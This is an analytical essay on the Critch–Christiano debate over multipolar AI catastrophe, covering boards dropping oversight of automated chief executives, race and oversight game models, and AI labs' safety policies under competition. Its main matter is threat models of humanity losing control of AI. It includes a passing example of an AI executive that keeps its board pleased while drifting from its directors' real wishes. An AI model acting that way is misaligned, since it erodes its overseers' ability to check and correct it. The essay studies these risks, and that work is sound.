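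Christiano argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would do nearly everything that the companies in the story do. It would automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible. It would differ only in what happened to the proceeds. Competition may force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine who eventually benefits from the investment. It also doesn't favour companies that value production for its own sake, because a company that produces to pay its shareholders' pensions can be just as productive. He added that Critch's argument would seem to apply equally to people trading with one another. People who produce more gain influence, yet most of what they make ends up as things that people want, so Critch needed to explain what changes when aligned machines take over the trading.

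Christiano then asked why the automated chief executive doesn't explain the situation when the board can't tell whether the company is serving people or appeasing them. An aligned one should want the board's help, since the company is heading for an outcome that both would consider equally bad. He also argued that when food and oxygen run short, somebody is still building factories and supplying electricity, and AI systems that worked for people would put the same effort into food and air.

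He could think of two explanations for the moment when a company stops benefiting people. Perhaps aligned chief executives had handed over to unaligned ones, which would make the disaster an ordinary failure of alignment. Or perhaps the chief executives still wanted to benefit people but would lose to their rivals if they did. In that case, Critch needed to describe the trade-off, because a company could presumably gather resources as fast as its rivals and still let shareholders decide what to do with them.

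Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had a similar reaction. She thought the software in these stories failed its own users and owners in the familiar way, and that competition between companies played no special part. On her reading, the Production Web story does have culprits.

### Companies that are nearly aligned

Critch's first answer was that Christiano treated alignment as a matter of yes or no, when it comes in degrees. Research may bring AI systems very close to full alignment, but Critch thought it unsafe to treat "very close" as "fully". He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near it. (It is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.)

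The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if the shortfalls multiply. Suppose each AI system designs its successor, and each successor keeps 99.99% of its predecessor's concern for people. After a million generations, almost none would be left. But if one company makes a million separate decisions, and each gives shareholders 99.99% of what they could have had, the shareholders still end up with 99.99% of the total. So anyone using this argument has to explain how the error passes from one step to the next. Critch did consider that errors might shrink instead, because a system close enough to full alignment might tend to move the rest of the way, but he doubted that many systems would be close enough.

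Another participant in the discussion answered Christiano's question differently, denying that companies aim to benefit shareholders even now. They aim at a high share price, which can hurt a shareholder. A company may raise its share price by polluting the town where she lives, by locking her in as a customer and then overcharging her, or by ruining a rival whose shares she also owns. These mechanisms are specific and already operate without AI. They explain why companies serve their shareholders badly, but they don't come close to explaining why companies would let their shareholders suffocate.

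### Boards that stop checking

Critch's most useful answer was about board meetings. He supposes that an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions closer to what the directors want. The directors come to see these meetings as slow, bureaucratic and bad for the company's competitiveness, so they tell the chief executive to act without them more and more often. They do this even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to strike a deal, partly, Critch says, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

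Nobody in this account wants the outcome, but someone decides each step that leads to it. Each board chooses whether to keep the check-ins, and expects to lose business to faster companies if it keeps them, as long as its rivals go without. The phrase "competitive pressure to increase production" left open who was under pressure, what they would lose by resisting, and why they couldn't agree to resist together.

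An investigator could also test whether the account is true by measuring how long check-ins delay decisions, and whether companies that hold them lose contracts as a result. She could read board minutes to see whether directors mentioned rivals when they dropped the meetings. The best test would be to compare these companies with ones that have no rivals, such as a local water supplier. If those boards dropped the check-ins just as quickly, competition would not be the main reason. The directors might have found that the chief executive was usually right and that the meetings were dull.

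Critch would still have to explain why rivals' speed also rules out lighter oversight. A board could let its automated chief executive act at full speed and review a sample of its decisions every month, or cap what it may spend without approval. Another participant asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't arrange the agreement themselves. Any of them could describe the problem to its board, propose a way to slow down, and approach other companies whose chief executives had reached the same conclusion. Critch's mention of antitrust law answers part of this, since a scheme that is illegal for directors is presumably illegal for their software. But legislators could change the law, and would have a strong reason to.

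Christiano considered the chief executive in this example a central case of misalignment, not a slight one, because it keeps the directors happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. If you have to check on an assistant every day to stop him from taking your property and refusing to return it, the problem is with the assistant. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the AI systems in it are misaligned.

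Someone else in the discussion suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different check-ins. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, a system that needs them is nearly aligned and the board is to blame for skipping them, but if each one takes a large share of the work that went into training the system, a system that needs them was never under control. The same person guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI systems grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market. Asking how much work a check-in takes is better than asking whether the system "is aligned", because people can measure the work.

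Carl Shulman, a researcher who took Christiano's side, said that it was really hard to make Critch's scenarios happen without an extreme failure of alignment. Another participant replied by adapting one of Critch's stories about war. Two countries hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but less competent than the countries' leaders believe. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation and honestly persuade the leaders that this is the best strategy. Something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to stop it, even though every person and system has tried to do the right thing. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that bad at judging the risk. The reply was that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at everything else. Here too, turning the story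 into decisions led to a specific disagreement, about whether leaders can tell how good their systems are at avoiding war.

### A mechanism that stayed vague

Critch also tried to explain what a company or country would gain by neglecting human values. (Christiano thought preserving them would mean giving up very little, so the two disagree about how much.) Critch asks us to imagine two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within the first, a subculture develops that puts efficient business above those values, but the change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The subculture makes the first culture more productive, until it begins to threaten the second. By then the first culture's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, and the second culture lets a similar one develop to keep up. The AI systems in this version do what their owners want, but the owners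 no longer care about preserving humanity.

Christiano asked why the subculture would do better initially, since people who care about human flourishing can also save, invest and build efficient companies. Critch answered that these people would often gain influence most easily by investing in the subculture's companies or copying them. There would then be more such companies, and they would cooperate easily because they had the same goal. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage by that stage, but this didn't explain how it got ahead.

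He was also unsure why the companies would cooperate. If some American widget makers gave their know-how to Chinese ones, they would do worse than those that sold it, so competition ought to weed them out. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is ordinary trade, and companies that cared about people would make the same deal. Critch then said he would try to sort out the main confusions in a new post. Unlike the check-ins, this mechanism is missing the most important part, a reason why companies that neglect people grow faster than the others.

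### The practice and the catastrophe

The loss of control and the loss of human life need different explanations, but Critch's agent-agnostic explanation covers both in one sentence, as if competition explained them in the same way. Competition could keep boards dropping check-ins, since a board that saves time and wins contracts this way has a reason to continue, and its rivals have a reason to copy it.

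Human extinction can happen only once and benefits nobody, so no function explains it. It would be a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. Anyone telling this story still has to explain how companies come to destroy the water supply after their boards stop checking on them. Proof that competition discourages check-ins would not establish that causal claim, because neglected companies might only waste money, or treat customers badly until a new board took over.

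One part of that claim is that people couldn't reverse course when things went wrong. Critch and Christiano explain this differently. In Critch's third version, a government would have to fight the people who depend on the companies, among others. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described humans having made some collective system much more powerful than themselves. They have no alternative to it, it could stop them, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of whom are no longer human, don't want the changes undone. Researchers could begin to study human dependence, the obstacle in Critch's version, now by asking how long a town or a hospital could manage without its automated suppliers. To study the obstacle in Christiano's version, they would have to examine the AI systems to find out what those systems want.

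### What the exchange settled

Critch and Christiano ended up closer than their opening positions suggested. Both thought that competition leads companies to produce and invest heavily. Critch was willing to call the companies in his story misaligned in Christiano's sense, although he preferred "imperfectly aligned". Christiano granted that even an aligned AI system wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining, and that people's ability to coordinate is a critical factor in almost any such story. Critch's own view was that "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem". He also agreed with Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, that the story needs both failures, because it would not be very plausible if AI systems reliably served their owners or if the owners could agree to slow down.

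Rewritten this way, the Production Web story needs AI systems that serve their owners imperfectly and boards that knowingly give up some control over them. Competition explains why the boards do so. Calling the outcome a disaster without a culprit is fair if that means nobody planned it, but misleading if it means that better AI systems or more careful boards would have made no difference.

The exchange left open how much work a check-in would take, how much business a careful company would lose, and why a neglected company would turn against its owners instead of merely serving them badly. Nobody produced data on these questions, so the discussion clarified the claims without testing them. Critch estimated a chance of at least 10% that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of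 a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk in either case. Neither broke his estimate down by steps, so it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about boards, AI systems or how governments would respond.

### Four claims about competition

"Competition will make companies drop oversight" can mean that boards expect to lose out if they are careful, that careful companies shrink, or that boards repeat and copy whatever seems to work. It can also mean that companies would drop oversight again if somebody made them restore it. Any of the first three processes could produce this resilience. All four claims may be true at once, but each needs its own evidence, as with the garment maker's low wages.

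| Claim | What happens to the check-ins | What the story must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Each board drops them because it expects to lose business to faster rivals | Who decides and between what options; what they expect others to do; who would make the careful choice costly, and how; why they can't agree to stop |
| Selection | Some boards never held them, for whatever reason, and their companies grow while the others shrink | How companies differ; how much that difference affects growth or survival; what keeps a company, or those that descend from it, the same afterwards |
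| Learning from feedback | A board skips one, has a good quarter and skips the next, or copies a successful rival that did | Who learns; what counts as a reward; how soon it follows; whether the harm ever shows up in it |
| Resilience | A regulator brings them back, and boards drop them again when enforcement ends | Which disturbance; what would restore the practice, and how quickly; how large a disturbance would end it for good |

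## When each actor's own incentives are the mechanism

A board that drops its check-ins because it expects to lose contracts to faster rivals is acting on a consequence it foresees for itself. So are the governments in Scott Alexander's arms race example and the actors in many other stories about Moloch. Elster would call these explanations intentional, so someone telling such a story doesn't have to find a hidden feedback loop.

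Stories that blame competition have to describe the situation the actors face: who the players are, what options each has, what each would get from every combination of choices, what each knows about the others, and why they can't agree on something better. Naming the players takes care because people in a company can have different incentives from the company itself. For example, a chief executive who expects to leave in two years may gain from a decision that badly harms the company over ten.

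### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two rival firms use AI to run their businesses, and each decides every year whether to keep human oversight of the AI's decisions or drop it. If both keep it, each earns 3. If both drop it, each earns 1, because neither gains an advantage and both lose money to mistakes nobody caught. If only one drops it, it takes customers from its rival and earns 4, while the rival earns 0.

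| A firm's own profit | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps oversight | 3 | 0 |
| Firm drops oversight | 4 | 1 |

In a single year, if the rival keeps oversight, a firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops oversight, the firm earns 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. The firm earns more by dropping oversight either way, so both firms drop it and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

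Both firms understand the situation, and talking wouldn't help, because a firm that trusted its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own. An enforceable contract would help if it fined a firm more than 1 for dropping oversight, since each firm would then do better by keeping oversight whatever its rival did. The story therefore needs a reason why nobody can impose such a fine. Perhaps antitrust law forbids the contract, as Critch suggested for his boards, or perhaps neither firm can check what the other is doing.

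Rivals usually meet again the next year, and this can change the answer. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit that arrives next year. Suppose each firm keeps oversight for as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other ever drops it. Two firms that follow this rule earn 3 every year, and the whole stream is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A firm that breaks the rule earns 4 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping oversight is at least as good when

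3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ has to be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. At δ = 1/2, keeping oversight is worth 6 and dropping it is worth 5, but at δ = 1/5, keeping it is worth 3.75 and dropping it is worth 4.25. The threat behind the rule is believable because, once one firm has dropped oversight for good, the other earns 1 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it.

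A firm that discounts at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91, well above the threshold of one third. Anyone who claims that competition makes oversight impossible therefore has to explain why firms like these can't sustain it. The firms may expect the contest to end soon. If a firm sees a 70% chance that somebody wins outright within the year, its δ falls to 0.91 × 0.3, or about 0.27. Cheating may also go unnoticed for a while. If the rival takes two years to find out, the cheating firm earns 4 in both years, and δ has to be at least the square root of 1/3, about 0.58. If both firms know which year will be the last, they drop oversight in that year because there is no later cooperation to lose, then in the year before for the same reason, and so on back to the start.

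Patience also does not guarantee that firms will keep oversight. Even when δ is close to 1, two firms that each expect the other to drop oversight every year will both drop it every year.

### When assurance is enough

Suppose instead that a firm that drops oversight alone earns 2 rather than 4, perhaps because some of its customers prefer a supervised supplier. If its rival keeps oversight, a firm now earns 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. If its rival drops oversight, the firm still earns 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. It is now an equilibrium for both firms to keep oversight, even in a single year, and it is still an equilibrium for both to drop it. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare.

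Here, a firm that thinks its rival will keep oversight with probability p expects 3p from keeping its own and 2p + (1 − p) from dropping it, so it keeps oversight when p is at least 1/2. A published inspection report might give each firm that much confidence in the other, even without a fine. With the original payoffs no report could help, because dropping oversight earns 1 more than keeping it at every value of p.

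Stories about Moloch include both kinds. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, nobody wants to shock himself or punish anyone, so a credible announcement that everyone will stop on the same day could end the practice. A credible announcement that all his armed states will disarm on the same day would tempt one of them to keep its weapons and invade a neighbour.

To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, an investigator has to find out what a firm gains by dropping oversight while its rival keeps it. Asking the firm doesn't settle this, because in both games a firm prefers everybody keeping oversight to everybody dropping it, and can truthfully say it would like an agreement. The informative cases are those where a firm is sure that its rival is being careful and the rival could not find out about, or respond to, a lapse. This might happen when a regulator binds only the rival. If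 the firm keeps oversight anyway, the game looks like a stag hunt. If the rival can respond, keeping oversight shows less, since a patient firm in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same.

Changing one parameter can turn one game into the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race between two companies in which a company that always cuts corners loses everything with some probability. Suppose each company can only be careful throughout or careless throughout. Against a careful rival, a careful company expects 59 points, and a careless one gets 121.6 if it escapes disaster. Carelessness therefore has the higher expected score until the chance of losing everything reaches 1 − 59/121.6, about 52%. Against a careless rival, a careful company expects only 5.4 points, and a careless one gets 68 if it escapes, so carelessness has the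 higher expected score until the chance reaches about 92%. Between 52% and 92% the companies are in a stag hunt, and above 92% the only equilibrium is for both to be careful.

The same figures also give a lower boundary. Two careless companies each expect 68 points, reduced by the risk of losing everything, which is more than 59 when that risk is below about 13%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only between 13% and 52%, because below 13% both companies are content to race.

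Looking at one round at a time would hide all this. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe work moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round, while safe work moves it forward 1. Unsafe work also pays better in every round. Its downside comes only at the end, through a risk that grows with each unsafe round. An analyst who saw only quarterly profits would see a prisoner's dilemma, however large or small that risk was.

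### A race with one winner

Many AI stories describe a race to build one decisive system instead of a rivalry that goes on year after year. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled such a race. (Shulman is the researcher who later argued with Critch, and Bostrom is the author of *Superintelligence*.)

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of "enmity"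 between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But if it wins, its chance of causing a disaster is also higher by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by lowering its safety.

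Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1), 2 teams | μ = 1, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 6), 2 teams | μ = 6, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
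| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely with five teams than with two.

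According to the abstract, danger grows the more the teams know about one another and themselves. The results support only part of that. Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, as the left half of the table shows. More competitors and more transparency therefore each increase the danger only under some conditions.

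Less enmity always lowers the risk in the model, so a story about a race needs to include how bad losing would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar quantity in its model of two countries that choose between a race and a moratorium. The winner of a safe race gets 1, and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. A company that expects to earn a decent living in second place has little reason to gamble, while a government that expects the winner to dominate it has a strong reason to. Historians and diplomats are better placed than modellers to judge which expectation is realistic.

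### A race in which firms can respond

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose once and never see what the others chose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) differs mainly in letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any moment, and a larger gap never makes it less likely. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

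Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, where they let safety catch up and then advance together at its speed. They express the danger of racing as one number, which they call the effective hazard. When it is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level with safety will not pace forever. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen.

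In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level with safety would each earn 0.4 per unit of their initial profit by pacing together, and about 0.345 by racing together. But a firm that is slightly ahead would earn 0.3396 by slowing down for a while against a rival that never slows down, and 0.3448 by continuing to race, so it races. This is close to a stag hunt, because both firms prefer pacing together but neither can bring that about alone.

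The low-hazard case also ends in a race, but it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to seek an agreement. They count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so a risk small enough to suit both firms could be far too large for everybody else. A story in which nobody wants the race would then be wrong, even if nobody wants the disaster. A law might help the public in this case, but an agreement between the firms would not.

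Secrecy restores the temptation to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's AI only after it is deployed. For a middle range of hazards, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short, because a firm that races in private can build up a lead before the other reacts. The two-year delay in the oversight example has the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities do. Both can be right, because Armstrong's teams choose only once and use information to decide how much to gamble, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can still change course and use it to catch cheats. Whether AI companies should publish what their internal systems can do depends partly on which description fits them.

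Firms may be rushing partly for reasons unrelated to their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the racing comes from discounting the future, how much from a hazard whose harm falls partly on others, and how much from the contest. An impatient firm would rush even without competitors, so a story that blames competition is right only if the contest accounts for a large part of the racing.

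### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. If "more protective" means more than the careless rival's, and every developer followed the same rule, safeguards would soon stop falling, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other. One developer without such a rule could still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, still describes the Preparedness Framework as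 the foundation of the company's approach.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this pledge with a conditional one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The earlier promise was less firm than it looked, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that older versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

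Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This is an argument that the careful firm's payoff is near 0. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

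An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
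- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to keep up, without necessarily delaying.

The list contains no promise for the case where a rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, which corresponds to the column in the two-firm example where the rival drops oversight. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in situations not on the list.

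These documents are good evidence that the companies' leaders think about rivals before they decide, which supports an incentive mechanism. Under selection alone, careless companies would grow without anyone planning for it. The documents also show where assurance could fail. Anthropic requires strong evidence about *all* competitors with such models, so one secretive developer is enough to release it from the second promise. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

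But the companies' statements don't reveal the payoffs. A firm in a stag hunt would say "We will keep our safeguards if the others keep theirs", and so would a patient firm in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that wanted to drop an expensive pledge for some other reason might also prefer to blame its rivals. Anthropic also gives a reason unrelated to competition, that fixed lists of required controls proved too rigid. Neither company says how many customers it would lose by waiting three months.

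What companies say also depends on the audience. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for investors as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, and that any slowdown must cover the whole industry. Investors like to hear that a company is in a hurry. But Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety work time to catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If they meant it, they prefer pacing together to racing together, and what stops them from agreeing needs an explanation. However, a company that intended to cheat would also want its rivals to slow down.

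Conduct is harder to fake, and the appendix offers a way to check it. If fear of rivals limits Anthropic's caution, the company should be more careful when it has a clear lead than when it doesn't. It may soon be possible to test this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, judging by what it expects of future models. The policy uses that threshold to reflect its definition of "highly capable", and the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

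If Anthropic did delay a model while its rivals pressed ahead, outsiders could begin to measure what a firm earns by being careful alone. They could count the customers and staff who left for faster rivals, and compare that loss with what the company would have lost by hurrying too. In the two-firm example, the careful firm earns 0 and would have earned 1 by joining in. If its real earnings were higher than 1, dropping oversight to match a careless rival would be a mistake, and a story in which competition forces firms to do so would need a different mechanism.

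## When selection among firms or AI systems is the mechanism

Selection can make oversight rarer without any manager foreseeing a loss. If banks that approve loans without human review grow faster than banks that review them, human review becomes rarer even if no bank changes its policy.

Anyone who explains the decline of review this way has to supply five things:

1. A population. Banks in different countries may not take customers from one another, so the story has to specify which banks compete.
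2. Differences in the trait. Some banks must already lend without review. If they all review their loans, selection can't begin until a bank stops for some other reason.
3. Transmission. Each bank has to keep its practice from year to year, and its new branches have to adopt it.
4. Differential growth or survival. Banks without review have to grow faster or fail less often, and the lack of review has to be the reason.
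5. Enough time. Conditions have to stay similar for long enough that small differences in growth add up.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions on variation, inheritance and reproduction in 1970. They don't mention genes, so they can hold for firms or software as well as for animals. Elster exempted competing firms from his criticism of functional explanation because competition can meet these conditions, but how well it meets them varies by market.

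### Lucky survivors

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that managers face too much uncertainty to know which decision will earn the most, and that economists don't need to assume they know. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes his criterion: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." It doesn't matter how a firm made its profit. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. They look like good planners, but they were lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, other travellers would get through, although nobody had changed route.

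Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict which drivers will still be on the road without asking them anything. Similarly, an analyst who knew what keeps AI companies solvent could predict which kinds will be common. Her prediction would fail if a court made companies pay for their software's mistakes, because the ruling would change what keeps them solvent.

In 1953 Milton Friedman defended the usual assumption that firms act as if they maximised their returns. He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to fit this assumption prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a set of papers on evolutionary theories of business strategy points out that Alchian made a weaker claim, that selection would leave firms that do relatively well but are not necessarily the best possible.

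The economist Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for Friedman to be right. Profitable firms would have to expand, for example, although an owner may prefer to take the money out. They would also have to keep doing whatever made them profitable, because otherwise last year's success wouldn't predict next year's.

Another difficulty is that the market rewards what a firm does, whatever the reasoning behind it. One baker may set her prices by careful calculation and another by habit. While costs stay the same, both may charge the best price and earn the same profit. When flour doubles in price, only the baker who calculates will adjust. A market that has been stable for years may therefore be full of firms that can't adjust when conditions change.

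Friedman's claim holds up best where firms can grow only by reinvesting their own profits. It may fail where they can also attract investors, who may back a firm that isn't the most profitable. This matters for AI companies, which can lose money for years while investors believe in them.

In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory without Friedman's assumption. Their firms follow routines, which work roughly like genes. A firm that earns enough keeps its routines and expands, and one that doesn't looks for better routines by experimenting or copying other firms. Unlike animals, these firms don't have offspring, and they look for new routines on purpose.

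The difference between Alchian and Friedman affects how careful a company can be. If only the most profitable companies survive, a company has to drop oversight as soon as it costs anything. If every company that covers its costs survives, a company can keep oversight for as long as its customers will pay for it.

### The Price equation

Average oversight in an industry can fall because careful firms lose ground or because careful firms become less careful. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two causes:

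Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a firm's level of oversight, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Its growth factor, w, is its size next year divided by its size this year. A bar over a letter and the symbol E both mean an average over all firms, and Δz is the change in a firm's own oversight during the year. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms with more oversight tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

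The equation follows from the definition of an average. If all firms start at the same size and we weight each by its size next year, average oversight next year is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. If we then subtract this year's average, z̄, and substitute Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄, we get the equation.

Suppose half the firms have full oversight and don't grow (z = 1, w = 1.0), and the other half have no oversight and grow by 10% (z = 0, w = 1.1). The average growth factor is w̄ = 1.05, and average oversight is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 − 1.05 × 0.5 = −0.025, and dividing it by 1.05 gives −0.024. If no firm changes its oversight, average oversight falls from 0.5 to 0.476.

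Now suppose the careful firms also copy their faster rivals a little and cut their own oversight by 0.1. The second term becomes 0.5 × 1.0 × (−0.1)/1.05, or −0.048. Average oversight falls by 0.071 in total, and two thirds of that fall comes from imitation. An observer who saw only the total might wrongly attribute most of it to selection, with reckless firms driving out careful ones.

A researcher could apply the equation to real firms by surveying their oversight twice, a year apart, and recording their revenue for both years. But it doesn't show what caused the growth. Young software firms may have little oversight and also grow fast because demand for software is rising. Their growth would make the covariance negative even if a steel mill that dropped its oversight would grow no faster. The second term is also hard to interpret because it combines all changes in oversight within firms,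 whether a firm copied a rival, obeyed a regulator or hired a new chief executive.

### How fast selection works

When careless firms hold 10% of the market, the ratio of their share to the careful firms' share is 1/9. At 90% it is 9, so the ratio has to grow 81-fold for careless firms to go from 10% to 90%. If their growth rate is higher by s a year, the ratio grows by a factor of e^s each year, and selection takes (ln 81)/s years, or about 4.4/s, to produce this change.

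The careless firms need about 220 years to take over an industry if their growth advantage is 0.02, or two percentage points a year, and 22 years if it is 0.2. Few industries keep the same technology, laws and customers for 220 years, so selection alone is unlikely to transform one when the advantage is small.

Imitation can be much faster than selection. In the example above, selection alone would bring average oversight down to about 0.28 after ten years. If the careful firms also cut their oversight by 0.1 every year, the average would reach zero. For selection alone to take careless firms from 10% to 90% of a market in ten years, they would have to outgrow the careful ones by about 55% every year. So a prediction that competition will end human control of companies within a decade depends mainly on managers foreseeing losses or copying rivals, unless careless firms have an enormous growth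 advantage.

### Evidence from real firms

Large productivity differences between firms persist in markets. In a 2011 survey of the research, Chad Syverson reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

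Productivity still affects which firms survive, but so does demand. In 2008 Syverson, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger published a study of American plants whose products hardly differ from one maker to the next, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and ice. Earlier studies had mostly measured a plant's productivity by its revenue, so a plant that charged high prices looked efficient. Because these products are uniform, the three economists could measure physical output and prices separately. Efficient plants tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. The market selected for profit, which an inefficient plant can earn if its customers have reasons to stay. A company with expensive human oversight may survive for the same reason.

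Selection can also be strong. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in labour productivity in American shops during the 1990s came from more productive new shops replacing ones that closed. Existing shops hardly improved. Large national chains opened many of the productive new shops. Chains are good at transmission because they can set up each new shop like the last.

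More recent work suggests that selection for productivity has weakened. In 2020 Haltiwanger, Ryan Decker, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda reported that American businesses' hiring had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s, although differences in productivity between businesses had widened.

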